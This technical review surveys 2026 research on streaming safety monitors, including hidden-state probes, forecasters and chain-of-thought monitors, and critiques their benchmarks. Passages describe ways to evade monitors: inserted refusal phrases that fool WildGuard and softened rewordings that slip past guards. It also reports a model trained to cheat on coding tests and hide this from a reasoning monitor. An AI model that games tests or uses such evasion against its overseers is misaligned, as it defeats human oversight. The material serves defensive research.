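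False alarms are much rarer on everyday requests. The same version flagged 0.2% of answers to Alpaca's ordinary instructions and 4.4% of answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

Sending flagged answers to a second guard removes some of these mistakes. With PGuard on a larger Qwen model, this cut the share of Alpaca answers blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%. The second guard can't recover harmful answers that PGuard never flags, so recall on answers in a jailbreak test stayed at 86.4%, which is probably 19 of only 22 harmful answers, judging by the percentages. The version of the probe with moving averages reduced the serving system's throughput by at most 2.3%, while running a second large guard raised the cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times that of the chat model alone.

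### Early alarms among the answers it caught

Lin and colleagues measured how early PGuard detects harmful answers by replaying its scores on them and recording the first token whose score crossed a threshold. Among the answers it detected, 86.3% crossed the threshold within the first 10% of their length and 92.3% within the first 20%.

The calculation excludes harmful answers that never cross the threshold, because they have no first crossing. If PGuard detects a share $d$ of all harmful answers, it flags $0.863d$ of them within the first tenth. That is 74% if $d$ is 86%, and 52% if $d$ is 60%.

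The replay doesn't compare the alarms with the places where harm begins, so some early alarms may come before any harm and be reactions to the query. The replay also uses a score at every token, whereas the accuracy tests use one score in ten. Using one in ten could delay an alarm by up to nine tokens.

Adding memory through a moving average makes the alarms last longer. About 93% of the answers that the moving-average versions flagged had at least 50 consecutive tokens with a score above 0.5, compared with 60–69% for the versions without memory. A provider could therefore require a long run of high scores and lose few real detections, although the smoothing can also prolong a false alarm.

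### NExT-Guard: finding the signal without token labels

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder in its main method instead of training a classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number, or feature, tends to respond to a recognisable pattern in the text. Researchers have already published sparse autoencoders for several open models, so a developer may not have to train one.

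The method needs only conversations with a safe or unsafe label for the whole text. It records the highest value that each feature reaches in each conversation, then scores feature $j$ by how well it separates the two groups:

$$r_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of those values and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A feature that averages 4 on unsafe conversations and 1 on safe ones scores 1.5 if both standard deviations are 1, but only 0.5 if the standard deviation on unsafe conversations is 5. The formula therefore favours features that respond consistently. The method keeps the 32 highest-scoring features, sums their values at each token, weighted by $r_j$, and stops the answer when the total exceeds a threshold.

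The total is computed separately for each token, so a false spike at one token can stop a harmless answer. Some features may also respond to a dangerous topic whether or not the answer is harmful. When Lin and colleagues ran NExT-Guard on Qwen3 8B, it flagged 58.4% of the harmless XSTest answers and 29.9% of those from OR-Bench. They chose the threshold themselves because there was no official setting, so a better threshold may exist.

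Fang and colleagues report much better results for NExT-Guard, with an average F1 of 84.3 on answers against 77.0 for the best of the other streaming guards. Its whole lead comes from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the other guard 63.7. On the remaining two benchmarks, NExT-Guard averaged 82.1 and the other guard 83.7. The SafeRLHF result is also hard to interpret because the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model scored 61.7 in Fang and colleagues' test and 93.0 in the PGuard team's, so the samples or settings must have differed considerably.

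The main version also reads the hidden states of Qwen3Guard rather than those of the model writing the answer, so it still needs a second model. But when the team used the ordinary Qwen3 8B instead, F1 stayed between 80 and 85, which suggests that a chat model's own states contain much the same information.

Human annotators marked where harm began in 300 answers in which it was easy to locate. The distribution of NExT-Guard's alarm positions closely matched that of the human marks, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to react too early. This is encouraging, but similar distributions don't show that the alarms were in the right place in individual answers. If harm began 10% of the way through one answer and 60% of the way through another, alarms at 60% and 10% respectively would produce a perfect match.

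### TRACE: a risk that only accumulates

A score for the current token can fall again after a harmful passage. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, instead accumulate risk over the whole answer. TRACE first assigns each hidden state to the nearest of 800 typical patterns, which the paper calls concepts. A GRU then reads the hidden state together with information about its concept, including how often that concept appears in harmful answers. At each token it outputs a hazard $q_t$, the estimated chance that harm appears at this token if it hasn't appeared already. The cumulative risk is

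$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1 - q_i)$$

and the system can stop the answer when $R_t$ reaches 0.5. Because the risk never falls, several weak signs of harm can add up to an alarm. So can many tiny errors. With a hazard of 0.1% at every token, the risk is 9.5% after 100 tokens and passes 50% after 693. To finish without an alarm, a harmless answer of 2,000 tokens needs an average hazard below about 0.035%.

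The training takes this into account. It needs only a label for the whole answer, and for a harmless answer the loss is

$$-\log(1 - R_T) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log(1 - q_t)$$

Every token with a hazard above zero adds to this sum, so the detector learns to keep hazards very low throughout a long harmless answer. For a harmful answer, the loss is $-\log R_T$, and a single high hazard can bring it close to zero.

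Garg and colleagues compared TRACE with Kelp, another detector that reads hidden states, on two datasets for each of three chat models. Kelp uses the highest score so far, so its score can't fall, like TRACE's, but it doesn't add up weak signs as TRACE does. TRACE raised fewer false alarms in five of the six tests. On Qwen3 8B's answers to WildGuard prompts, for example, it flagged 4.5% of safe answers and Kelp flagged 7.5%. In the sixth test, TRACE flagged more safe answers than Kelp (8.1% against 6.7%) and typically reacted later, but it caught more harmful answers (87.0% against 82.4%). Some of Kelp's results differ from the published ones because the team had to rebuild it. On one of the two datasets, most of both detectors' false alarms came from the longest fifth of answers, so the training hasn't removed the effect of length.

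TRACE can also change an answer instead of stopping it. When a token belongs to a concept associated with harm, the system rotates the token's hidden state towards a nearby harmless concept, and the model continues from there. With Qwen3 8B and WildGuard, this cut harmful answers from 87.3% to 30.6% on prompts that had originally produced one, while refusals on the other prompts rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%. A false alarm matters less here because the user still gets an answer. But the editing isn't very selective, since it changed at least one token in 1,081 of 1,441 safe answers.

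The recorded concepts are supposed to help a reviewer understand such mistakes. A language model could consistently name only about half of the concepts. Those it labelled harmful made up 6.0% of the record for correctly flagged answers and 5.0% for wrongly flagged ones, so the record does little to help a reviewer tell real alarms from false ones.

### Whose judgement the probe reports

A probe reads the generating model's hidden states, but its standard of harm comes from the labels in its training data. Li and Xue's labels came from another company's guard model. A developer could train a second probe on the same states to detect financial advice or spoilers, and its success wouldn't show that the model treats either as harmful. High accuracy shows that the states contain information that separates the two labels, but not that the model uses this information when it generates text.

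The computation a probe adds further weakens the claim that the model is judging its own answer. A linear probe can use only the information available in a weighted sum of the hidden state, whereas PGuard's GRU combines evidence across tokens in ways that the chat model may not. SafeProbing and Progressive Self-Reflection come closer to self-judgement because their scores are the probabilities that the model, or a tuned copy of it, assigns to words about harm.

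For the human-labelled comparison, Li and Xue fed existing BeaverTails answers through their model, and the probe still detected harm even though the model had not written them. So the probe can work from how the model represents the text it reads, without relying on signs of what the model is going to write next. Two other systems, ForeSight and AERIC, use hidden states to forecast how an unfinished answer will end.

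The probe shares the model's blind spots. Li and Xue's probe agreed least with the guard on text disguised with sound-alike Chinese words or altered letters. PGuard could also miss attacks that leave little trace in the hidden states, and Lin and colleagues suggest deep role-play as a possible example. Neither team tested its probe against an attacker who knew about it. A probe may also catch only what the model would have refused anyway.

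### When the underlying model changes

Updating the chat model changes what its hidden states mean, so a probe trained before the update may no longer be reliable. It still produces a score at every token, with no sign that the scores have become unreliable. A separate guard reads text, so it can keep working after the update, although the new model may write in a style that the guard handles less well.

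According to Lin and colleagues, PGuard's layers must be chosen again and the detector retrained for every model, even one from the same family. It also needs new thresholds. In the GRU version, the threshold for economic crime in text answers is 79% on Qwen3 8B and 49% on Qwen3.5 9B. Using one model's threshold on the other could greatly change the number of false alarms and misses.

After the chat model is updated, a developer can reuse the labelled text by running the same conversations through the new model and training a new probe on the resulting states. The conversations needn't come from the new model. When Garg and colleagues trained TRACE for one chat model on labelled answers from another, F1 stayed within 0.055 of the result with the model's own answers. Smaller updates may affect a detector less, because NExT-Guard is based on the premise that a sparse autoencoder made for a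 base model still works after that model has been trained into a guard. A provider that lets customers fine-tune the chat model would still have to check the false alarm rate for each customer's version, even though the probe's weights don't change.

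## Forecasting how an unfinished answer will end

To train a forecaster, developers let unfinished answers continue and label each one by how it ends. A forecaster often has to give its estimate before any harmful passage has been written, so it can't learn only from answers with the harmful passage marked, as a monitor that detects existing harm can.

### One ending or sixteen

Suppose a model has written ten tokens of an answer and has a 25% chance of continuing in a harmful way. If the developer lets the model finish once and a judge labels the result, the label is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the developer samples 16 continuations from the same point and 4 are harmful, the label is 4/16 = 0.25. With $J$ equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate of the forecast $h_t$ from $N$ continuations is

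$$\hat h_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J\big(y^{(n)}\big)$$

Its typical error is $\sqrt{h_t(1-h_t)/N}$. In the example, that is 0.43 with one continuation and 0.11 with 16.

A label from a single ending is noisy but unbiased, provided the monitored model wrote that ending. Under binary cross-entropy, one example labelled 0.25 has the same gradient as the average over 16 copies, 4 labelled 1 and 12 labelled 0. A monitor trained on enough single endings can therefore learn the same forecast as one trained on averaged labels. Averaging over sampled endings needs fewer prompts, but the model has to write many endings for each.

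A single ending is weaker evidence of how safe the model is. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a model can refuse in one answer even when a harmful continuation was fairly likely. In the example, a user who regenerated the rest of the answer five times would get at least one harmful version about 76% of the time.

### Predicting from the first token

In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to forecast a single ending for each answer from the hidden states after the first generated token. They gave prompts from five safety datasets to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, let the models finish, and had three other language models judge each answer. They kept only the answers on which all three judges agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the hard cases, including 122 of Llama's 550 answers to the HarmEval dataset.

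At each layer, a linear classifier learns to separate harmful from harmless endings, while a penalty pushes most of its weights to zero. ForeSight keeps the dimensions with the largest weights, groups those that vary together across the training prompts, and averages each group. On HarmEval, this reduced Llama's 92,160 numbers to 648, which a small neural network converts into a probability. Accuracy and F1 were each about five points higher than with all 92,160.

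ForeSight's F1 for Llama ranged from 63.7 to 79.3 across the five datasets, and it beat the best alternative on four of them by 1.4 to 9.7 points. Some of the alternatives were language models that judged the first ten tokens of the answer. According to the paper's main text, these models also received the user's prompt, but the instructions in its appendix describe their input as only the opening of the answer. Without the prompt, they would have had far less information to judge from.

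The larger gains for Qwen mean little because Qwen rarely answered harmfully. The judges agreed on 467 of its HarmEval answers, and only 9 of those were harmful. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 94 answers, only one of them harmful. ForeSight would then have caught the harmful answer with one false alarm, and the best alternative would have caught it with nine. Those eight extra false alarms would account for ForeSight's entire 26.5-point lead in F1 on this dataset.

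ForeSight also transferred poorly between datasets. When Wang, Wei and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other four, its average F1 ranged from 41.9 to 59.3 for Llama and from 58.7 to 72.2 for Qwen. Some of its false alarms came from sensitive prompts that the model answered safely or evasively. In those cases, the first-token state apparently reflected the danger of the request more than it reflected the model's coming response.

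### Predicting from next-token probabilities

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, sample 16 continuations from each early state. Their guard doesn't need hidden states. It reads the probabilities that the chat model gave to its 50 likeliest tokens at each step, so one guard can work with several chat models. Since these models divide text into tokens differently, ProbGuard converts each candidate token $j$ at step $i$ into a vector $e_{i,j}$ in its own vocabulary and averages the vectors, weighted by the probabilities $\bar p_{i,j}$ after rescaling them to sum to 1:

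$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} \bar p_{i,j}\, e_{i,j}$$

Suppose the chat model gives "Sure" a probability of 60% and "I" a probability of 40%, but samples "I". A guard that reads the text gets only "I", while ProbGuard gets a mixture in which "Sure" has more weight.

For training, Huang and colleagues gave 3,000 harmful prompts to three chat models and interrupted the answers after 5 to 15 tokens. Each continuation ran for up to 512 tokens, and a judge called CalibEval labelled it. The safe or unsafe verdict from 16 continuations differed from the verdict from 128 in 3.6% of cases. Using 32 would have reduced this to 2.8% but required twice the computation.

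Huang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the sampled one. After ten tokens, ProbGuard's score averaged 0.029 over three chat models and three datasets, against 0.142 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best of the 13 alternatives. A gap was expected, since Qwen3Guard wasn't trained to predict these proportions. The sampled labels probably matter more than the next-token probabilities, since replacing those probabilities with the drawn tokens raised ProbGuard's score only from 0.014 to 0.016 on Qwen3 8B and from 0.023 to 0.029 on Llama 3 8B.

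In tests of six jailbreak methods against Qwen3 8B, ProbGuard read only the first ten steps of each answer and cut average attack success from 53.8% to 0.8% on AdvBench and from 37.8% to 0.7% on HarmBench. Llama Guard 3 cut average attack success to 3.7% on AdvBench and 1.2% on HarmBench. Huang and colleagues don't report how many harmless answers ProbGuard would stop at the same threshold, so its advantage could come partly from stopping more answers of every kind.

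The forecast also depends on the judge. CalibEval agreed with one dataset's own labels 94% of the time, while GPT-5, which judged the attacks, labelled 41% of that dataset's safe answers harmful. If GPT-5 had labelled the continuations, the same unfinished answers would often have received higher risk estimates.

Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard also learns from 16 continuations, but four Llama and Qwen models write four each. This makes the labels less dependent on one model's behavior, but they may not match the risk of any particular model. If two of the models always refused from a given point in an answer and the other two always complied, the label would be 0.5, although each model's risk would be 0 or 1.

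On 813 harmful answers, StreamGuard's 8-billion-parameter version raised an alarm by the end of the first unsafe passage in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream raised one by that point in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. An alarm on the first word also counts as on time, so this measure doesn't show whether an alarm came too early. On the harmless answers in XSTest, the two guards had similar false alarm rates at this size, at 4.5% and 4.6%. The 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard raised more false alarms than a Qwen3Guard model of roughly the same size (6.0% against 4.9%).

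### Implicit harm in conversation

Some harmful answers contain no obviously dangerous words. A reply to someone in distress can be polite and sympathetic while it moves towards encouraging self-harm. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for such cases that asks a narrower question than how the answer will end. It predicts whether harm will begin within the next 16 tokens. If $o$ is the position where harm begins, the label at token $t$ is

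$$z_t = 1 \text{ if } 0 \le o - t \le 16, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The positions come from FineHarm, the sentence-labeled dataset that Li and colleagues made for the Streaming Content Monitor. FineHarm covers explicit harm, so AERIC has to generalize from it to implicit harm.

AERIC combines three linear scores computed from the chat model's hidden states. The hazard score $f_t$ predicts imminent harm. The support score $c_t$ looks for signs of a safe, supportive or calming reply, which should prevent alarms on replies that are merely emotional. The residual score $r_t$ measures how far the hidden state has moved from the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe replies. The team trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. The monitor raises an alarm when a moving average $m_t$ reaches a threshold:

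$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t, \qquad m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$$

The main test uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. These results are for Qwen3 8B's hidden states on two sets of implicitly harmful replies:

| Monitor | DiaSafety (conversation) | Harmful Advice |
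|---|---|---|
| Hazard score only | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Hazard and support scores | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| All three scores | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 0.683 | 0.822 |

On Harmful Advice, the forecast alone did much worse than Qwen3Guard, and nearly all of AERIC's improvement came from recognising supportive replies. The test also doesn't measure forecasting, because it uses the moving average at the end of a finished reply. The last ten tokens account for 97% of that average.

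To test early alarms, the team set AERIC's threshold to catch as many harmful FineHarm answers as possible within 16 tokens while triggering on at most 10% of safe ones. For Qwen3 8B, this caught 89.8% of the harmful answers. With a 5% limit on false triggers, it caught 76.6%.

*AERIC* also reports a test in which Qwen3 8B was told to answer 320 HarmBench requests directly, without refusing. AERIC raised alarms on 57.5% of the answers by token 8 and 64.4% by token 64, compared with 4.7% and 10.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The false-alarm budget applied only to AERIC, while Qwen3Guard kept its usual threshold, so the gap may partly reflect different tolerances for false alarms. AERIC probably also reacts strongly to the request itself, since nearly nine-tenths of its alarms came in the first eight tokens. The answers weren't labeled for harmfulness, so some alarms may have interrupted harmless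 answers.

AERIC's clearest advantage is speed. Its monitor added 2.3% to the time needed to generate an answer, and Qwen3Guard-Stream added 79.4%.

### Predicting the text before judging it

A monitor could also write out how it expects the answer to continue and use that text when judging the answer. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to check alarms from a small streaming guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B. The guard can stop an answer at the word "overdose" even if the answer is about preventing one.

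When the guard flags a token, a copy of the guard with a LoRA adapter writes a short summary of the likely continuation. The copy then reasons about the whole answer and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if the guard and the copy both judge it unsafe. The copy was trained on summaries and reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for answers cut off at random points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each summary with the real continuation, and the team discarded poor matches.

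The team also gave the streaming guard further training, meant to pass on what the reasoning examples teach about safety. Let $g_s$ be the gradient from examples with a safety label for every token and $g_r$ the gradient from the reasoning examples. The method keeps only the part of $g_r$ that lies along $g_s$ and adds it to $g_s$:

$$g_s + c\,g_s = (1+c)\,g_s, \qquad c = \frac{g_r \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}$$

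The result is a multiple of $g_s$, so the reasoning examples can change the size of the guard's training step but not its direction.

The table gives averages over four sets of harmless but sensitive requests and four jailbreak methods. The first figure is the over-refusal rate, and the second is attack success:

| Version | GPT-4o writes the answers | DeepSeek-R1 writes the answers |
|---|---|---|
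| Original streaming guard | 28.4%, 17.2% | 19.4%, 8.6% |
| Further training only | 28.7%, 12.0% | 20.9%, 6.5% |
| Second verdict only | 7.1%, 17.1% | 9.3%, 8.7% |
| Both | 7.2%, 12.5% | 9.4%, 6.4% |

The second verdict accounts for the whole reduction in over-refusal and lets few additional attacks through. But removing it takes out both the predicted summary and the reasoning, so Wang, Shen and colleagues can't say how much the prediction contributes. A copy that only reasoned about the text so far might do nearly as well. It would also be useful to compare the further training with the same amount of ordinary training on the token labels, since the reasoning examples only rescale the training steps taken on those labels.

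The chat model keeps writing while the copy reasons, which avoids a pause at every alarm. The copy can write up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict. If the copy took three seconds and the chat model wrote 50 tokens per second, the answer would grow by 150 tokens, and the user would see them unless the system held them back.

### Forecasting from unfinished reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This gives a monitor more time and more text, but the reasoning doesn't always match what the model does next. In one example from *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), a model wrote that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then gave the harmful instructions anyway.

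To make labels, the team cut each chain of thought after every sentence and sampled one final answer from the model at each cut. A judge marked each answer safe or unsafe. Each label therefore describes whether the model would have answered safely if it had stopped thinking there, based on that one sample.

They compared monitors that read the text with a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of a sentence. The figures below are F1 scores for finding the safe answers, which were the minority, from s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model. Each column is a set of harmful requests:

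| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier trained for this task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmfulness classifier supplied with the test set | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Probe on hidden states | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe also did better than the full GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students on a smaller test of 60 examples. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. In interviews afterwards, the students who had studied the examples seemed to have picked up on irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning.

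The probe's lead is less consistent on other models. For a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probe had a better F1 on StrongReject (58.0 against 52.4 for the best text monitor) but a lower AUPRC (54.2 against 61.1). F1 is measured at a single threshold and AUPRC over the full range, so the text monitor ranked the answers better overall.

Chan and colleagues also report that the probe could predict, from the hidden state after 20 sentences of reasoning, whether an answer written up to 50 sentences later would be safe. A system could then stop an unsafe answer before the model started writing it, and save the computation that the remaining reasoning would have used.

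### Training the reasoning to predict the answer

If a chain of thought is a poor guide to the answer, a developer can try to change the chain instead of the monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that makes its own output easier to predict. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ pairs of a chain of thought $z_i$ and an output $o_i$. The reward for a pair is

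$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. Suppose the output is the single token "yes", with a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If "yes" were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero because the reasoning wouldn't help to predict it.

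A model could exploit this reward by developing a private code, in which some odd phrase in the reasoning always led to "yes". The training therefore penalises changes in the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. It also concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular monitor.

The clearest figures come from a model that had been trained to pass the visible tests on programming tasks and hide its cheating from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught 1.4% of the model's cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the training omitted the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% but wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest solutions. The new training also reduced the model's cheating rate from 86.3% to 26.6%.

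Anwar and colleagues also trained models that had no such deliberate fault. After this training, text monitors, which read the reasoning, and probes on hidden states both predicted unsafe behaviour better across three benchmarks. The training improves what both kinds of monitor use, so the choice between them may matter less.

### Stopping answers that would have been safe

The main objection to acting on a forecast is that it punishes the model and the user for something that may never happen. How serious this is depends on the threshold. If a forecast is exactly right and the system stops an answer at a score of $h$, the answer had a $1-h$ chance of ending safely. Stopping every answer like the one with 4 harmful continuations in 16 would block three safe answers for each harmful one.

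That can still be reasonable if harmful answers are costly enough. Let $C_h$ be the cost of letting a harmful answer through and $C_s$ the cost of stopping a safe one. If the system has to decide immediately, stopping is better when

$$h > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_h}$$

If letting a harmful answer through is nine times as bad as stopping a safe one, the threshold for stopping is a forecast probability of harm of 0.1. Nine out of ten answers stopped at exactly that score would have been safe. A provider might accept that error rate for questions about nerve agents but not for medical questions.

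Often the system doesn't have to decide immediately. In the same example, ten more tokens might distinguish the 4 harmful continuations from the 12 safe ones. A system that withheld those tokens could then stop the 4 and release the rest. A moderate forecast is therefore a better reason to delay the text than to end the answer. AERIC's 16-token horizon fits this approach well because it concerns harm that a short buffer could still catch.

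The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the answer would have ended. Replacing one refusal with another does little damage, and ForeSight's false alarms on evasive answers are partly of this kind. Stopping a useful answer about overdose prevention is much worse, but each counts as one false alarm. Developers could measure false alarms on useful answers separately, and FreoStream's tests on harmless but sensitive requests come close to this.

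The system can also respond to a forecast of harm without ending the conversation. Wang, Wei and colleagues tried drawing a new first token when ForeSight predicted harm. In 25 cases where Llama had answered harmfully, they found a low-risk first token in 21, and 17 of the final answers were safe. They didn't compare this with drawing a new first token at random, which would also have produced some safe answers. *AERIC* suggests asking the user a clarifying question or sending the case to a person, since an abrupt stop can leave a confusing fragment.

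Once a system is in use, its operator can't tell which of the stopped answers would have been safe, because they have no endings. The operator could let the model finish a random sample of them without showing the user and have a judge label the results. If only 40% of the answers stopped at a score of 0.7 turned out harmful, the forecasts would be too high and the threshold would need to change.

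## Tests of what these monitors add

A monitor is useful only when it stops a harmful answer that the model would otherwise have completed. If the model would have refused anyway, an alarm just replaces one refusal with another. Recall on a set of harmful texts does not distinguish between these cases. Studies from September and October 2026 measure the difference more directly, by checking how models respond to the requests or by using the model's own refusals as a baseline.

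### Query labels against answer labels

Mishra and colleagues gave prompts to seven open models and obtained 41,944 usable prompt-answer pairs, each with two labels. The first label, from the source dataset, is whether the prompt is malicious or benign. The second, from a Gemini model, is whether the answer complies with a malicious intent. The two labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

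Prompt labels are more useful than this suggests, because almost all the errors come from malicious prompts that drew safe answers. The 3,178 malicious prompts drew about 22,200 answers, and only 1,535 answers in the whole collection were harmful. The agreement rate implies that nearly all of those came from malicious prompts. A filter that blocked every malicious prompt would therefore have missed very little harm, but at least 93% of the answers it blocked would have been safe. The low number of misses follows partly from the definition of harm, since an answer can hardly comply with malicious intent if the prompt has none.

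On this evidence, the advantage of judging answers is that it avoids blocking safe ones. It is unclear how useful those answers are. About 84% of the malicious prompts are attempts to override a model's instructions, which may still draw a useful answer, but Mishra and colleagues don't report the 93% figure separately for these prompts and plainly harmful requests.

A prompt label also can't reflect differences in how models answer the same prompt. Of the 509 prompts that at least one model answered harmfully, 159 got a harmful answer from exactly one model, and 43 got one from all three Gemma models and no others. A filter shared by all seven models has to block every prompt that any of them would answer harmfully.

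The answer labels are themselves uncertain. Two people and the Gemini judge agreed on 90% of 1,050 audited pairs, but one person marked 161 answers harmful and the other marked 103. This disagreement is far too small to explain the gap between the two kinds of label.

### How much the first third of an answer reveals

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with complete answers. They tested each one with the answer withheld, with part of it and with all of it. The last column below shows how much of the full score each classifier could already reach from the query:

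| Classifier | AUPRC, query only | AUPRC, query and full answer | Query-only share of full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 65% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 71% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 6% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 55% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 72% |

After 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-answer AUPRC, but four of them reached more than half of that score from the query alone. A classifier that rose from 72% of its full score on the query alone to 90% after 30% of the answer would have gained only about 64% of what the complete answer adds. Llama Guard gives stronger evidence. After 30% of the answer, its AUPRC was about 0.78, and it had made 87% of the improvement it got from the whole answer. Its query-only score may be unfairly low, because it had learned to judge answers. Mishra and colleagues didn't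 train a classifier on queries alone.

The classifiers were not trained on partial answers, and their thresholds were set using complete ones, so a monitor built for early decisions might do better. *PGuard*, for example, raised most of its correct alarms within the first tenth of the answer.

But a live monitor can't check an answer at 30% of its length, because it doesn't know how long the answer will be. The length of the prefix may also help the classifier guess whether the answer is harmful, since 30% of a 40-token refusal is 12 tokens, while 30% of an 800-token set of instructions is 240. Mishra and colleagues also never ran the complete system that stops or continues an answer, so they can't say how many safe answers it would interrupt or how much harmful text would get out before it stopped an answer.

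Some of the early signal may also come from the wording of refusals. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences such as "I cannot fulfill your request" into harmful answers. When placed at the start of an answer, at least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless in 37.7% of 282 cases. Unrelated or neutral sentences did so in 0.7%. WildGuard caught 67% of these answers without the added sentences, so an attacker who could choose the best of the three for each answer would reduce its recall to about 30%.

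WildGuard's training data explain much of this. They contain 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. Two guards trained on more varied safe replies were much less sensitive, changing their verdicts in about 5% of cases. If Mishra and colleagues' safe answers to malicious prompts were mostly refusals, their classifiers could have learned the same shortcut. Answers that apologise and then comply would better test whether these classifiers detect harm. Lenin and colleagues explicitly include such answers among those HaloGuard should catch.

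### The same request in softer words

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) examined the opposite problem, harmful requests that get past a query check. Karne had a language model rewrite each of 647 requests from three public test sets at three levels of explicitness. In the worked example, about stealing from an elderly woman, the indirect version asks how a character in a story might take financial advantage of a neighbour unnoticed. The direct version asks how to take the woman's money without her realising, and the blunt version asks for a foolproof plan to rob her and get away with it.

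A question about a story may not be the same request as the original. Two language models checked every set of wordings for a change in intent. Two people reviewed 100 of the sets, and one judged that 97 preserved the intent while the other judged that all 100 did. Karne also graded the answers against the original request, so an answer that only suited a milder question wouldn't count as harmful.

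Gemma 4 31B wrote eight responses to each version, and Karne counted a request as answered if at least one complied. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It always refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. For 297 of these (86%), two automatic graders both found at least one harmful answer. These figures count the worst of eight attempts, so a user who asked once would get a harmful answer less often.

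Karne set each monitor to flag about 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The table shows recall on the indirect requests, split by whether the model refused or answered them. The last column counts how many of the 344 requests got past the monitor in a wording that the model answered:

| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Missed out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
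| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

The first four read text, and gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about a written policy before judging. The last three read the chat model's hidden states. Latent Guard compares the state for a new request with the average states for known harmful and harmless requests. Reading the states gave no advantage on the requests that mattered. Karne repeated the text-guard tests with Qwen3 32B as the chat model, and the best guard missed 195 of 470 such requests.

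Refused and answered requests at the same level are different requests, so the model may have answered milder ones. Karne split the text guards' results into eight kinds of harm, and the guards' combined recall was higher on refused requests in every group, but severity could still differ within a group. Comparing blunt and indirect wordings of the same requests avoids this problem. Llama Guard flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones, while Qwen3Guard flagged 99% and 40%.

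### Why the monitors miss the same requests

Ding and colleagues' models often recognised a disguised request as harmful and still answered it. Softer wording also seems to weaken the recognition. Karne measured how far Gemma's hidden state pointed in a direction associated with harm. The 344 requests scored lower in the version the model answered than in the blunt version, by 3.8 times the standard deviation among ordinary prompts.

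Qwen3Guard's own states showed a similar decline. To test whether explicitness affects its verdict, Karne calculated the average difference between its hidden states for blunt and indirect versions of requests. Adding that difference to the states for answered indirect requests raised the share flagged from 26% to 100% without changing the text. The same kind of difference, calculated from harmless requests, raised the share to 96%. A random change of equal size had no effect. The guard therefore appears to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, although Karne ran this experiment on only one guard.

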